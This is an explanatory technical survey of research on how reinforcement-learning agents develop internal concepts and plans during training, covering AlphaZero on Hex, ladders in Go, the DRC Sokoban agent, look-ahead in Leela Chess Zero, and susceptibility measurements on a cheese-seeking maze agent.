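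$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

A hypothetical probe that scored 95% on real boards and 80% on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 15 percentage points. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang on probing language models.

The control works especially well for a network without built-in geometry. If the initial weights are random and treat all cells alike, shuffling the cells should make no difference on average, and selectivity should start near zero. Any selectivity at later checkpoints then comes from training. However, the agent never encounters boards like the shuffled ones in play, and the network may process them poorly in general, which would lower the control's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concept.

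In the trained network, probes detect both short-term and long-term concepts well above the shuffled baseline. Long-term concepts are easiest to detect in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers, plausibly because the final layers must output a move and a value, and a concept that immediately decides the game nearly determines both.

### Positions with one winning move

Selectivity measures only what an outsider can read from the agent, so the team also built test positions in which the agent's move shows whether it uses a concept. They placed the smallest set of pieces that forms the concept at a random spot on the board, connected both players' pieces to their edges, and added unrelated pieces to make the position valid. In a bridge test, White fills one of the two empty cells. Black wins by filling the other and loses with any other move. The team used 100 positions per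 concept, again with three seeds.

The positions have to be forced because AlphaZero's loss treats slow and quick wins alike. If several moves win, the agent may ignore a bridge it could have completed, and the experimenter learns nothing from that. The team found that pass rates fell when the agent wasn't forced, and attributed this to longer routes to victory.

They recorded three things at each checkpoint. One was how often the search chose the correct move, and another was how often the network alone did so. The last was a more lenient measure, based on the scores (logits) that the search gives to moves before converting them into probabilities. The measure counts a position if

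$$\frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\ell}}{s} > 1$$

where $\ell_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct move's score, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average over all moves and $s$ is their standard deviation. A move can meet this condition and still lose out to another move.

### The order of events

The agent begins to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. The lenient measure rises first, followed by the search's pass rate and then the network's. Lovering and colleagues interpret the early rise as "pre-conceptual" information, which the agent turns into dependable play around 60% of the way through training. Probe accuracy begins to improve only after behaviour does, and both settle near the end of training. The exceptions are bottlenecks and escapes, which probes detect easily. The team suggests that probes have fewer arrangements of these to learn because they occur only along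 the edges.

For most concepts in Hex, the agent with search played the right move before a linear probe could read the concept well from its network.

Parts of this sequence would appear almost however the agent learned. In most positions, the top-scoring move also scores well above average, so the lenient measure can hardly rise later than the search's pass rate. The gap between them shows a period in which the agent already favours the right move but does not reliably choose it. It does not establish a separate stage of learning, because a policy that improved at a steady rate would also meet the lenient measure first.

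The checkpoints are also too far apart to show whether there was a phase change. There are about 20, so only about two fall between 50% and 60% of training. Each pass rate from 100 positions has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, or about 3 points when the three seeds are pooled, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise.

The supplement repeats the tests on three more of Jones's networks, with two, four and eight layers. In all of them, both the search and the network pass the tests for positive concepts more often as training goes on, so the main result is unlikely to be an accident of one network. The agent's Elo rating also climbs over the same period, which makes the result harder to explain. Learning about bridges may have made the agent stronger, or a more general improvement, such as better judgement of who is winning, may have raised both the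 pass rates and the Elo rating.

### Learning the shape of the board

The network plausibly learns which cells touch before it learns patterns made of touching cells. The team checked this in the first layer, where each cell's weights form a list of numbers called its embedding. They multiplied two cells' embeddings entry by entry and added up the results. A large total means the layer treats the two cells similarly. They then ranked each cell's most similar partners and compared the ranking with distances on the board.

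About halfway through training, after the first gains on the behavioural tests, the cells with the most similar embeddings begin to match real neighbours on the board more closely. By the fifteenth of 20 checkpoints, they nearly match, apart from some distortion at the upper and lower edges. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the network does not learn the board first and concepts second.

This result applies only to the similarity of first-layer weights. A network can also represent adjacency in later layers, or in a form that this measure does not capture. Still, the result shows that a network doesn't need a tidy map of the board in its first layer to play a bridge correctly.

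### Whether concepts come from the search

The team explains the order by proposing that the search discovers a concept and the network then learns it. The loss does pull the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards those of the search. If the search finds that filling the second cell of a bridge wins, the network learns to suggest that move, and it could do so by representing bridges.

The search can find some of these moves without using a concept. In a bridge test where Black's pieces already reach both edges, filling the second cell ends the game, so a search that tries the move can identify the win from the rules alone. Passing such a test shows that the agent as a whole plays correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the agent recognises the bridge pattern and acts on it. Tests of larger templates are harder to pass by trial alone because the win may take several more moves.

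However, the search procedure doesn't learn, so when search passes more tests at a later checkpoint, some change in the network must be responsible. The team's claim that search finds concepts "before" the network can therefore only mean that search passes the tests before the network's own top move is correct and before a probe can read the concept.

The network's value output is a likely place for the earlier change. The search uses both outputs, $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$, while the network's pass rate depends on $\mathbf{p}$ alone. If the network first became better at distinguishing won positions from lost ones, the search would improve immediately and the network's choice of moves only later. The search depends even more on the network because the search tree is small. One endgame position in the supplement has 59 empty cells, so a search that spread its 64 tree positions evenly could look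 at each move about once and hardly any further ahead.

Lovering and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses about how such agents learn. Their design would not support a stronger claim, because they observed a series of checkpoints without intervening on the search or the network. Training otherwise identical agents with different amounts of search would test whether more search makes concepts appear earlier. The four networks in the supplement don't allow this comparison because they all used 64 positions. Another test would remove the representation of a bridge from a trained network and measure how often the search still finds the move.

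*Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?*, by the same five researchers, is a forerunner of the main study and does not revise its results. Konidaris, one of the five, lists it as a workshop paper from February 2022, ten months before the main study appeared at the NeurIPS conference. His publication list, which runs to 2026, includes no further paper on Hex.

### Pointless moves

The two negative concepts concern moves to avoid, so the team tested them differently. The agent played on against itself from a position with dead or captured cells, and it passed if it never filled one of them. It improved during training, but at the end it still made these pointless moves in about 25% of the tests.

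The agent most likely delays wins because a pointless move usually doesn't change who wins. In one endgame, one move wins immediately and another only sets up a bridge that wins a turn later. The agent gave the slower move the higher probability in most of 100 search runs. In a second position, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, and even a move that did nothing had a value close to 1. Of 100 games continued from there, 49 took more moves than necessary. MoHex finishes such games promptly because its programmers hard-coded a preference for the shortest connection.

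The discount factor in the REINFORCE formula would favor faster wins. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win ten steps later is worth only about 90% as much. AlphaZero's loss has no discount factor. The team mentions that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, may have behaved the same way in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, when commentators called its 167th move "slack".

The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the network represents dead cells. It is also not comparable with the pass rates for bridges, because those tests forced the agent to choose between winning and losing and these did not. Each test here covers the rest of a game, so the agent has many chances to fail. If it had 20 more moves and a 1.4% probability of wasting each one, it would fail about a quarter of the time. A fairer test would use positions where a single wasted move loses.

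Behavioural tests can therefore understate what an agent knows.

### Ladders in Go

Go also has ladders, and they show that a simple concept is not always learned early. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one empty neighbouring point. The defender plays there, which gives the group two empty neighbouring points. The attacker fills one of them, and these moves repeat diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. If it meets one of the defender's stones on the way, the group can escape.

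Human beginners learn to read ladders almost at once, because every step is forced and looks like the last. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate forerunner, learned Go entirely by self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) noted with surprise that it understood ladders only much later in training. They made the observation in passing and did not measure how the skill developed.

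Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) did so in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reimplementation of the same method. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), the program reached superhuman strength after two weeks of training on 2,000 graphics processors and beat professional players. The team collected 100 ladder positions and tested the program on them throughout training. Its play fluctuated considerably, tending to improve while the learning rate stayed fixed, get worse when they reduced the rate, and then recover. It still made ladder mistakes late in training, and raising the number of search simulations from 1,600 to 6,400 helped but did not eliminate them.

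These results add to the evidence from Hex by showing that skill at a concept can fall as well as rise, so there may be no single point in training when an agent "learned" it. A study with few checkpoints could catch the program at a temporary high or low. The results also point to a limit of the search, since a ladder's outcome may depend on a stone dozens of moves away, which the search can't reach unless it already follows the right line.

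As a rough calculation, if each simulation followed the forced move with probability 0.8 at every step, it would reach the fortieth move about once in 7,500 attempts, so a search with 1,600 simulations would usually miss the outcome. With a probability of 0.99 per step, about two in three simulations would get there. Real tree searches also use values and earlier visits to choose moves, but the same problem arises. The network has to favour the forced moves strongly before the search can reach the outcome, and it learns which moves to favour largely from the search.

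If this is right, AlphaZero-style agents learn a concept earlier when the search is deep enough to reach its benefit. This fits both bridges, which help quickly, and ladders, which help only later. It also fits Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero learned chess tactics before positional play, which McGrath and colleagues explained by the same limit on the search. None of these studies tested the explanation by varying the search during training, and other explanations are possible. For example, a ladder also requires the network to relate two distant parts of the board, which may be hard to learn at any search depth.

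The program could be strong in ordinary games without having mastered ladders, an elementary tactic, and adversarial opponents have since exploited other weaknesses in Go programs. A program may seldom lose self-play games because of such a weakness, since both players share it. When neither side reads ladders well, their games contain few long, correctly played ladders for the network to learn from.

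## How internal planning forms

In Hex and Go, it was hard to separate what AlphaZero-style networks had learned from what their search contributed. An agent with no search procedure, in training or in play, is a simpler case. If it looks ahead, the ability to do so must be encoded in its trained weights.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In the usual research version, the agent moves around walls on an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single bad push can make the level unsolvable long before the agent runs into the consequences.

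Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, studied an agent for such games called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has no built-in planner and is "model-free", meaning that no part of it is designed to predict the next state of the board. DRC is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from each move to the next, and this memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The standard version, DRC(3,3), runs a stack of three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick".

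This design suits planning on a grid, although it does not require the network to plan. Information can travel across the board square by square, and the network can keep unfinished computations in memory for the next move.

After a billion training steps on medium-difficulty levels, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of them. A larger variant with nine layers and one tick learned more slowly at first but reached 94%. Guez and colleagues found that the larger variant solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in 10 hours.

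The agent also solves more levels if it gets "thinking steps", during which the experimenter holds it still at the start of a level while its network keeps running. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six thinking steps raise its success rate by 4.7%. This is only indirect evidence of planning. An agent that merely reacted to the board would have little use for these steps, since the board doesn't change during them, but a network that starts each level with an empty memory might need a few steps to fill it, whatever it uses the memory for.

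### Reading the plan from the agent's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an internal plan in a DRC(3,3) agent. They trained the agent for 250 million transitions (single moves and their results) on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. They used IMPALA, which combines a policy gradient like that of REINFORCE with a learned value function. The agent gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off and gains 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. With a discount factor of 0.97, a bonus of 10 fifty moves away is worth about 2.2 now. That is more than the immediate reward of 1 for a push that makes the level unsolvable, so the reward favours planning ahead.

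The team guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map, with two facts about each square:

- The **agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not step there again.
- The **box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.

Suppose a box is two squares to the left of its target and the agent is about to push it straight there. For the box push direction, the box's square and the square between it and the target are labeled "right", and every other square is labeled "never". After the first push, the box's old square is relabeled "never".

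These labels are concepts in a broader sense than usual. Whether a chess queen is threatened depends only on the position, but these labels depend on what this agent goes on to do, so the team could assign them only after each episode ended.

Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict a square's label from the 32 numbers in one layer's memory of that square. Most labels are "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. They therefore averaged the F1 scores of the five labels. A label's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most squares with that label and is rarely wrong when it predicts that label. In the middle layer, the published scores average about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps. The same kind of probe fitted to the raw board scores only about 0.25 and 0.23, respectively.

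When a probe also takes in the eight neighbouring squares, its score for box pushes rises sharply on the raw board, to 0.52, but only from 0.93 to 0.95 on the agent's memory. The network evidently stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

The team also tested whether the agent instead stores an ordered list of its next moves. Probes that read a whole layer's memory predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board did. The agent seems to represent where things will move, but not at which step.

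Decoding the labels after every tick shows the plan as it forms. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Some routes change during planning. In one level, a box's route first runs down a corridor, where the box would cut the agent off from another box, but a few ticks later the route goes a longer way round. In another, two boxes first have routes to the same target, then one route switches to a free target. The team designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the agent can plan this way but not how often it does.

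A test with corridors gives firmer evidence that these routes take time to grow. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to solve that many when the corridor had ten squares, and three when it had fourteen. Longer corridors should require more thinking steps if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

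### Changing the plan

If the agent uses this map, editing it should send the agent a different way. Bush and colleagues edited the memory of a square by adding the weights that a probe had learned for a label:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_{x,y}$ holds the 32 numbers for the square at position $(x,y)$, and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the probe's weight vector for label $k$, such as "left".

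The team built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The team added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length.

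| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors work much better than the random ones, and the plan decoded after an edit also follows the long way. But the random vectors often succeed too, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across their results. The edits may therefore change the agent's route partly by disturbing the memory along the short way, which makes the agent avoid it. When the team edited only the start of the long way, success rates fell far more for the agent's route than for the box's. The edits to the box's route are thus better evidence that the agent follows a direction stored in its memory, although they succeed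 less often overall.

The result of a further test is harder to explain by disruption. The team made 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. Adding a direction, such as the one for a step into the corridor, to one or two squares let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. Random damage could make an agent take a worse route, but would rarely help it avoid a trap.

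In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited a DRC agent's memory on difficult levels they had not designed for the purpose. Each edit was the smallest change that raised a probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level. Edits to the box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

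The two teams seem to disagree about which part of the plan matters more, probably because the agent's planned steps affect its choice only when it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues tested the planned steps in levels where the agent first has to walk some distance, whereas in ordinary levels the box's route already determines many of the agent's steps.

### When the plan forms during training

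Bush and colleagues also looked for the plan earlier in training. They saved a checkpoint every 1 million transitions for the first 50 million of the 250 million. At each checkpoint they ran the agent on new episodes and fitted new probes, because the labels describe the agent's own behaviour, which changes as it learns.

The representations of both concepts form mostly early in training. After 50 million transitions, a fifth of the full run, the probe scores are somewhat lower than in the finished agent, so the representations improve slightly afterwards. Without checkpoints from the remaining 200 million transitions, it is unclear whether they improved gradually or suddenly late in training.

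To compare this with behaviour, the team tested the agent at each checkpoint on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many it could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. This number was higher at checkpoints with higher probe scores, for all three layers. The agent began to benefit reliably from the extra steps only once its representations of the two concepts were well formed.

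They then measured how much the decoded plan improved over those five thinking steps, from the first tick to the fifteenth. The ability to refine a plan also appears early, and checkpoints that refine their plans more tend to gain more levels. This result links the plan to behaviour more closely than the probe scores alone do, because it shows that the network uses the extra time to improve the plan.

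Readable plans and a benefit from thinking therefore appear over the same part of training. This would be expected if the agent plans with these representations, but general improvement could produce much of the same pattern. A novice that can solve almost no levels cannot solve many more by thinking. Its future moves may also be erratic, which makes the labels hard to predict from its memory. As the agent becomes competent, both measures rise, even if neither causes the other. The refinement measure also starts at the first tick, when the network has done only a third of its usual computation for one move, so any network that needs all three ticks would normally improve somewhat by the fifteenth. Comparing the third tick with the fifteenth would isolate the benefit of extra time.

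The Hex agent played the right move before a probe could read the concept well, whereas in Sokoban correct play and probe accuracy developed together. Part of this difference comes from how the concepts are defined. A bridge in Hex exists whether or not the agent knows how to use it. The Sokoban labels record the agent's own future moves, so they can become predictable only as its behaviour settles into a pattern.

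The team made its edits only on the fully trained agent. Repeating them at each checkpoint would show when the stored directions begin to control the agent's moves, which could be after a probe can first read them.

These results also do not establish a phase change. Bush and colleagues describe the change as early, but not as sudden, and they do not measure how steep it is. The checkpoints are one million transitions apart, or 0.4% of the run, so the data could show a short transition between two plateaus. But an ordinary learning curve also rises quickly and then improves slowly, and the curves come from a single agent. Confirming an abrupt change would take several training runs and a measurement of how long the rise lasts.

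The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues adds a second training run, in which a benefit from eight thinking steps emerges within 70 million training steps. The benefit then keeps growing on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones. The agent may still plan as much as before, because as it gets better at medium levels, it leaves fewer failures for thinking to correct. If thinking lets an agent solve a fifth of the levels it would otherwise fail, it adds 10 percentage points to the agent's success rate when the agent would fail half of all levels, but only 2 when it would fail a tenth. The gain from thinking time is therefore a poor measure of how much a network plans unless one also accounts for its success rate without thinking.

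The same study found that the agent learns to give itself more time to plan. At the start of some levels, it paces in a circle. Each step reduces its reward, but the decoded plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. To test this explanation, the team trained an agent that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The total number of steps it spent in cycles stayed the same, but it spent more of them standing still. This supports the idea that training rewards the delay itself, because the agent chose the way of waiting with the smaller penalty when it was available.

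Bush and colleagues also studied other architectures, which gives some idea of how much the plan depends on the network's design. They trained two other DRC agents for 100 million transitions each. One, with nine layers run once per move, solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% on medium levels from thinking. The other, with a single layer run nine times per move, solved 84.9% and gained 0.8%. Probes could read both concepts from both agents, though only from the later layers of the nine-layer agent. In a network with no memory between moves (a ResNet with 24 blocks), probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps improved up to about the sixteenth. This is consistent with the network working out the boxes' routes before its own steps. So neither repeated ticks nor memory is necessary for a plan to form, although all of these networks process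 the board as a grid, which makes a map of routes a natural solution.

### The planning circuit in a finished network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a DRC agent builds its plan. The team used the network from the 2024 study, which learned from 900,000 levels by the same method as Bush and colleagues' agent. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, which gives 96 channels in total. The team inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 of them, the "path channels", hold parts of planned routes. In one typical path channel, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right.

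The team therefore didn't need probes to read the plan. To check its labels, it erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference. Changing the values in the box-movement channels made the agent switch to an action the team had chosen in 86.3% of cases. Changing the agent-movement channels did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe.

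The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values on neighbouring squares. Some kernels respond to the board and mark a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent as the beginnings of routes. Others extend these routes. In a channel for moving right, one kernel extends a route forward from a box by copying a high value to the next square on the right, and another extends a route backward from a target by copying a high value to the next square on the left. Weaker kernels pass values between channels for different directions, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

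Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stops routes from growing through them. The same kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it. A route that ends at a wall therefore fades from the far end towards the box, and another route can replace it. This works as a form of backtracking, though no separate part of the network performs it.

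If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions inhibit each other on the square where the routes split. In a level with two equally good routes, one was slightly stronger at first and soon suppressed the other. When the team removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Other channels, which store moves for later, don't inhibit each other this way, so the network can keep two plans for the same square, such as moving one box right across it and later moving another down across it.

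These interventions locate the parts responsible, so this is a decision circuit in the strict sense. The team also used its description of the circuit to extend the agent's abilities. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, but multiplying the weights of the route-extending kernels by 1.4 stabilised longer routes and let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

It is less clear whether this amounts to search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, because the team found no sign that it assigns a value to each plan. The later study does find competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a route to a value, and conclude that the agent is a "mesa-optimiser",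 a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. But a route's strength does not reflect its length, even though each step reduces the reward. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect first, and in a case the team constructed, it took the longer of two routes. The agent therefore meets only part of the 2024 definition, because it compares possible routes without calculating how much reward each would bring.

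The mechanistic study covers only fully trained networks. It analyses one in detail and finds the same kinds of route-extending kernels and competing directions in four others, each trained independently. Training therefore reaches this solution reliably, at least with this architecture and game, but how it does so is still unknown. The route-extending kernels might form first and draw routes straight through walls until the negative signals develop, or all the parts might start weak and strengthen together. Both histories could produce the same final weights, and an early method that training later replaced might leave no trace in them.

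Since the kernels are weights, researchers could measure them in saved checkpoints without fitting a new probe for each one or relying on labels that change with the agent's behaviour. The three Sokoban studies share one author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so a check by an independent group would add more than another by the same researchers.

### Look-ahead in chess and foraging

Leela Chess Zero's network also looks ahead, but it trained on the results of a search, as AlphaZero's did, while the Sokoban agents learned only from reward. Leela's look-ahead may therefore be a compressed version of what the search found.

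In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied how a trained 15-layer Leela network solves tactical puzzles without search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they altered the activations for one square at a time and found that altering those for the destination of a future move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Blocking a single connection carrying information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first made the network less likely to choose the correct move. They could also predict the third move with a probe.

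*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats these tests on 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favours the winning move but the network finally chooses another. The look-ahead works much as usual in these puzzles, but later layers shift towards safer moves, and steering the network against that preference recovers the solution in 71.7% of cases. A behavioural test would wrongly suggest that the network had not looked ahead. If this also happened during training, such a test would date the skill too late. Neither study follows the network through training, so neither can show whether look-ahead formed gradually or when the preference for safe moves began to override it. The order of the layers does not show this either, because all 15 belong to the same finished network.

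Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in an agent that sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it in an arena of 96 by 96. To survive, the agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They trained its recurrent network with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and rewarded it for keeping health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum. In a new arena, the agent first explores in widening loops and later returns directly to places where it found food. Agents without memory do much worse.

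To look for a plan behind this behaviour, the researchers tried to predict the agent's past and future positions from its memory. If the memory encodes the agent's current position and heading, it already contains some information about where the agent will soon be, so a successful prediction does not necessarily mean that the agent has planned a route. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the agent to report its own position. Removing this task made agents perform worse in large arenas. When agents did train on it, the position information in their memory came partly from this task and not solely from learning to survive.

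The agent switches from exploring to returning within a single episode, while its weights stay fixed. This shows that a trained agent can use its memory to adapt to an unfamiliar arena. Researchers would need to run the same tests on earlier training checkpoints to find out when it acquired that ability.

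## Internal changes that behaviour does not show

In their first study of the cheese-seeking mouse, Elliott and colleagues found that the network's local learning coefficient (LLC) kept falling after the mouse's behaviour had settled. Because the LLC is a single number for the whole network, it can show that something inside is still changing, but not what. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the network into six components and measured how the complexity of each depends on where the mouse and the cheese start.

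In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left at random. In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it can. In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese. Training places the cheese anywhere with equal probability when the parameter α is 1, and more often in the top-left corner when α is lower.

### How a susceptibility works

A susceptibility measures how strongly a property of one network component responds to a small change in the training distribution. The term comes from physics, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives the example of a material whose magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* applied the idea to a small language model by shifting its training text towards legal documents, for example. For the mouse, the change makes one starting state (one pair of mouse and cheese positions) slightly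 more common. The measurement has four steps.

1. Take a checkpoint and choose a component. The six components are three convolutional blocks, which process the image of the grid, two feedforward layers, and the policy layer, which gives each of the four moves a score.
2. Sample many small random changes to that component's weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. The sampling favours changes that keep regret low and the weights close to the checkpoint.
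3. Average the extra regret over the samples. Multiplied by a constant, this average is the component's estimated LLC. It is higher when there are more independent ways of changing the weights that damage the policy.
4. Make one starting state slightly more common and calculate how much the average from step 3 changes.

The fourth step needs no new sampling, because the change equals a covariance over the samples already taken:

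$$\chi_C(s)=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\langle O_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(O_C,\;G-G_s\big)$$

$O_C$ is the extra regret when only component $C$ changes, and $\langle O_C\rangle_h$ is its average when a share $h$ of all episodes is switched to start from state $s$. $G$ is the regret over the usual mix of starting states, $G_s$ is the regret when every episode starts from $s$, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low regret. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together across samples, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

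In an invented example, four sampled versions of a component have extra regrets of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The last two do especially badly from state A, where $G_A$ exceeds $G$ by 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. If state A becomes more common, these two versions get less weight and the average extra regret falls, so the susceptibility is negative, at −0.01. From state B the excesses are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the susceptibility is +0.01. Elliott and colleagues interpret a negative value to mean that more episodes from that state would make the component simpler, and a positive value to mean that they would make it more complex.

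In practice, the team's estimator takes one of the averages in the covariance from samples in which all the network's weights vary, which matters for one of the checks below. Wang and colleagues also warn that theory gives little assurance that such samples closely follow the distribution they are meant to represent. In the mouse study, the team used settings that had worked for estimating the LLC and did not systematically test whether other settings would change the results. The grid is small enough that any policy's regret can be calculated exactly, which removes one source of error. The sampling took about 9,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as training all the agents.

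### From the last layers to the convolutional layers

The team followed ten runs with α = 0.6 through all three phases. In phase 1, the second feedforward layer and the policy layer account for most of the measured complexity. This makes sense for a policy that ignores its input, since damaging the layers that read the grid does not harm it. As phase 2 begins, the LLC of the convolutional blocks rises sharply and overtakes that of the later layers. The mouse must now partly account for where the cheese is, to avoid going too far up or left and missing it.

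This shift is mainly a check that the measurement works, since a policy that responds to the grid must use the layers that process it. The susceptibilities add more detail. Each starting state has six, one per component, and the team sorted the states into eight groups by where the mouse is relative to the cheese. In a "Right" state, for example, the mouse starts directly to the right of the cheese, and in a "Down-Right" state it starts below and to the right.

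In phase 1, the Right, Down-Right and Down states already stand out, while nearly all the others have susceptibilities close to zero. The states that stand out are those from which a mouse that only moves up and left can reach the cheese. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a latent geometric "understanding" of the environment, which affects the policy only from phase 2 on. But the grouping may reflect the task and the blind policy rather than knowledge stored in the weights. The susceptibility formula contains the regret from each starting state, and a mouse that moves up and left earns rewards only from these states, whatever its network represents.

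### Removing the streak states

A few states outside those three groups also stand out in phase 1, with susceptibilities about four times as large as those of the other states from which the phase 1 mouse earns nothing. In some of them, the cheese is one square to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse starts along the left wall. In the others, the cheese is one square below that corner and the mouse starts in the top row. The team calls these states "streaks" because they form thin lines in its plots. An 11 by 11 grid has only about 20 of them among its 14,520 starting states.

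The team guessed that these states help the network move from phase 2 to phase 3. To test this, they trained 100 agents without the streak states. As a control, they trained another 100 without the mirror-image states near the bottom-right corner.

| Training | Runs | In phase 3 by 5,000 updates | In phase 3 by the end (16,270 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Control states removed | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
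| Streak states removed | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

Without the streak states, a third of the runs did not reach phase 3, compared with about a tenth in the other two conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the share that reached it is 58–76%, well below the control's 83–95%. The streak states therefore help agents reach phase 3, although most agents get there without them.

The experiment changed the training data rather than the network, so it does not show that the internal structure from phase 1 is what helps. In a streak state, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up one step from the cheese, so a single unusual step earns a reward, and REINFORCE makes that step more likely. Removing the streaks therefore removes some of the easiest opportunities to discover that going to the corner is not always best. The control states offer no such near misses, because a mouse heading for the top-left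 corner moves away from the cheese. A stricter control would remove other states that lead the mouse just past the cheese but have small susceptibilities. Still, the measurement identified about 20 influential states before the transition they influence. The policy alone would not have identified them, because it is the same in every state during phase 1.

### Two clusters at the start of phase 3

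As phase 3 begins, the groups of states from which the mouse earned nothing in phase 2 form a second cloud with large positive susceptibilities, while the Right, Down-Right and Down states stay near or below zero. By this measure, more episodes from the newly mastered states would make the network more complex, while more from the old ones would leave it much the same or make it simpler. This split is not visible in the mouse's behaviour, because the mouse now takes a shortest path to the cheese from everywhere.

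Elliott and colleagues interpret the clusters as a mixture of algorithms. If the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse, heading for the corner already leads towards it, so the network had to learn something new only for the other states. They suggest that it kept a simple routine for the old states and added a more complex one for the rest. In its purest form, this would be a program with a branch:

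$$F_w(x)=\begin{cases}F^1_{w_1}(x) & \text{if } x\in X_1\\[2pt] F^2_{w_2}(x) & \text{if } x\in X_2\end{cases}$$

The network handles inputs in $X_1$ with one routine, which uses weights $w_1$, and inputs in $X_2$ with another, which uses weights $w_2$. Both routines can give correct answers even if one is more complex than the other. Making one kind of input more common would then mostly test the weights of one routine. The team does not claim that the network divides this cleanly, and it may only rely more on certain weights for some states than for others.

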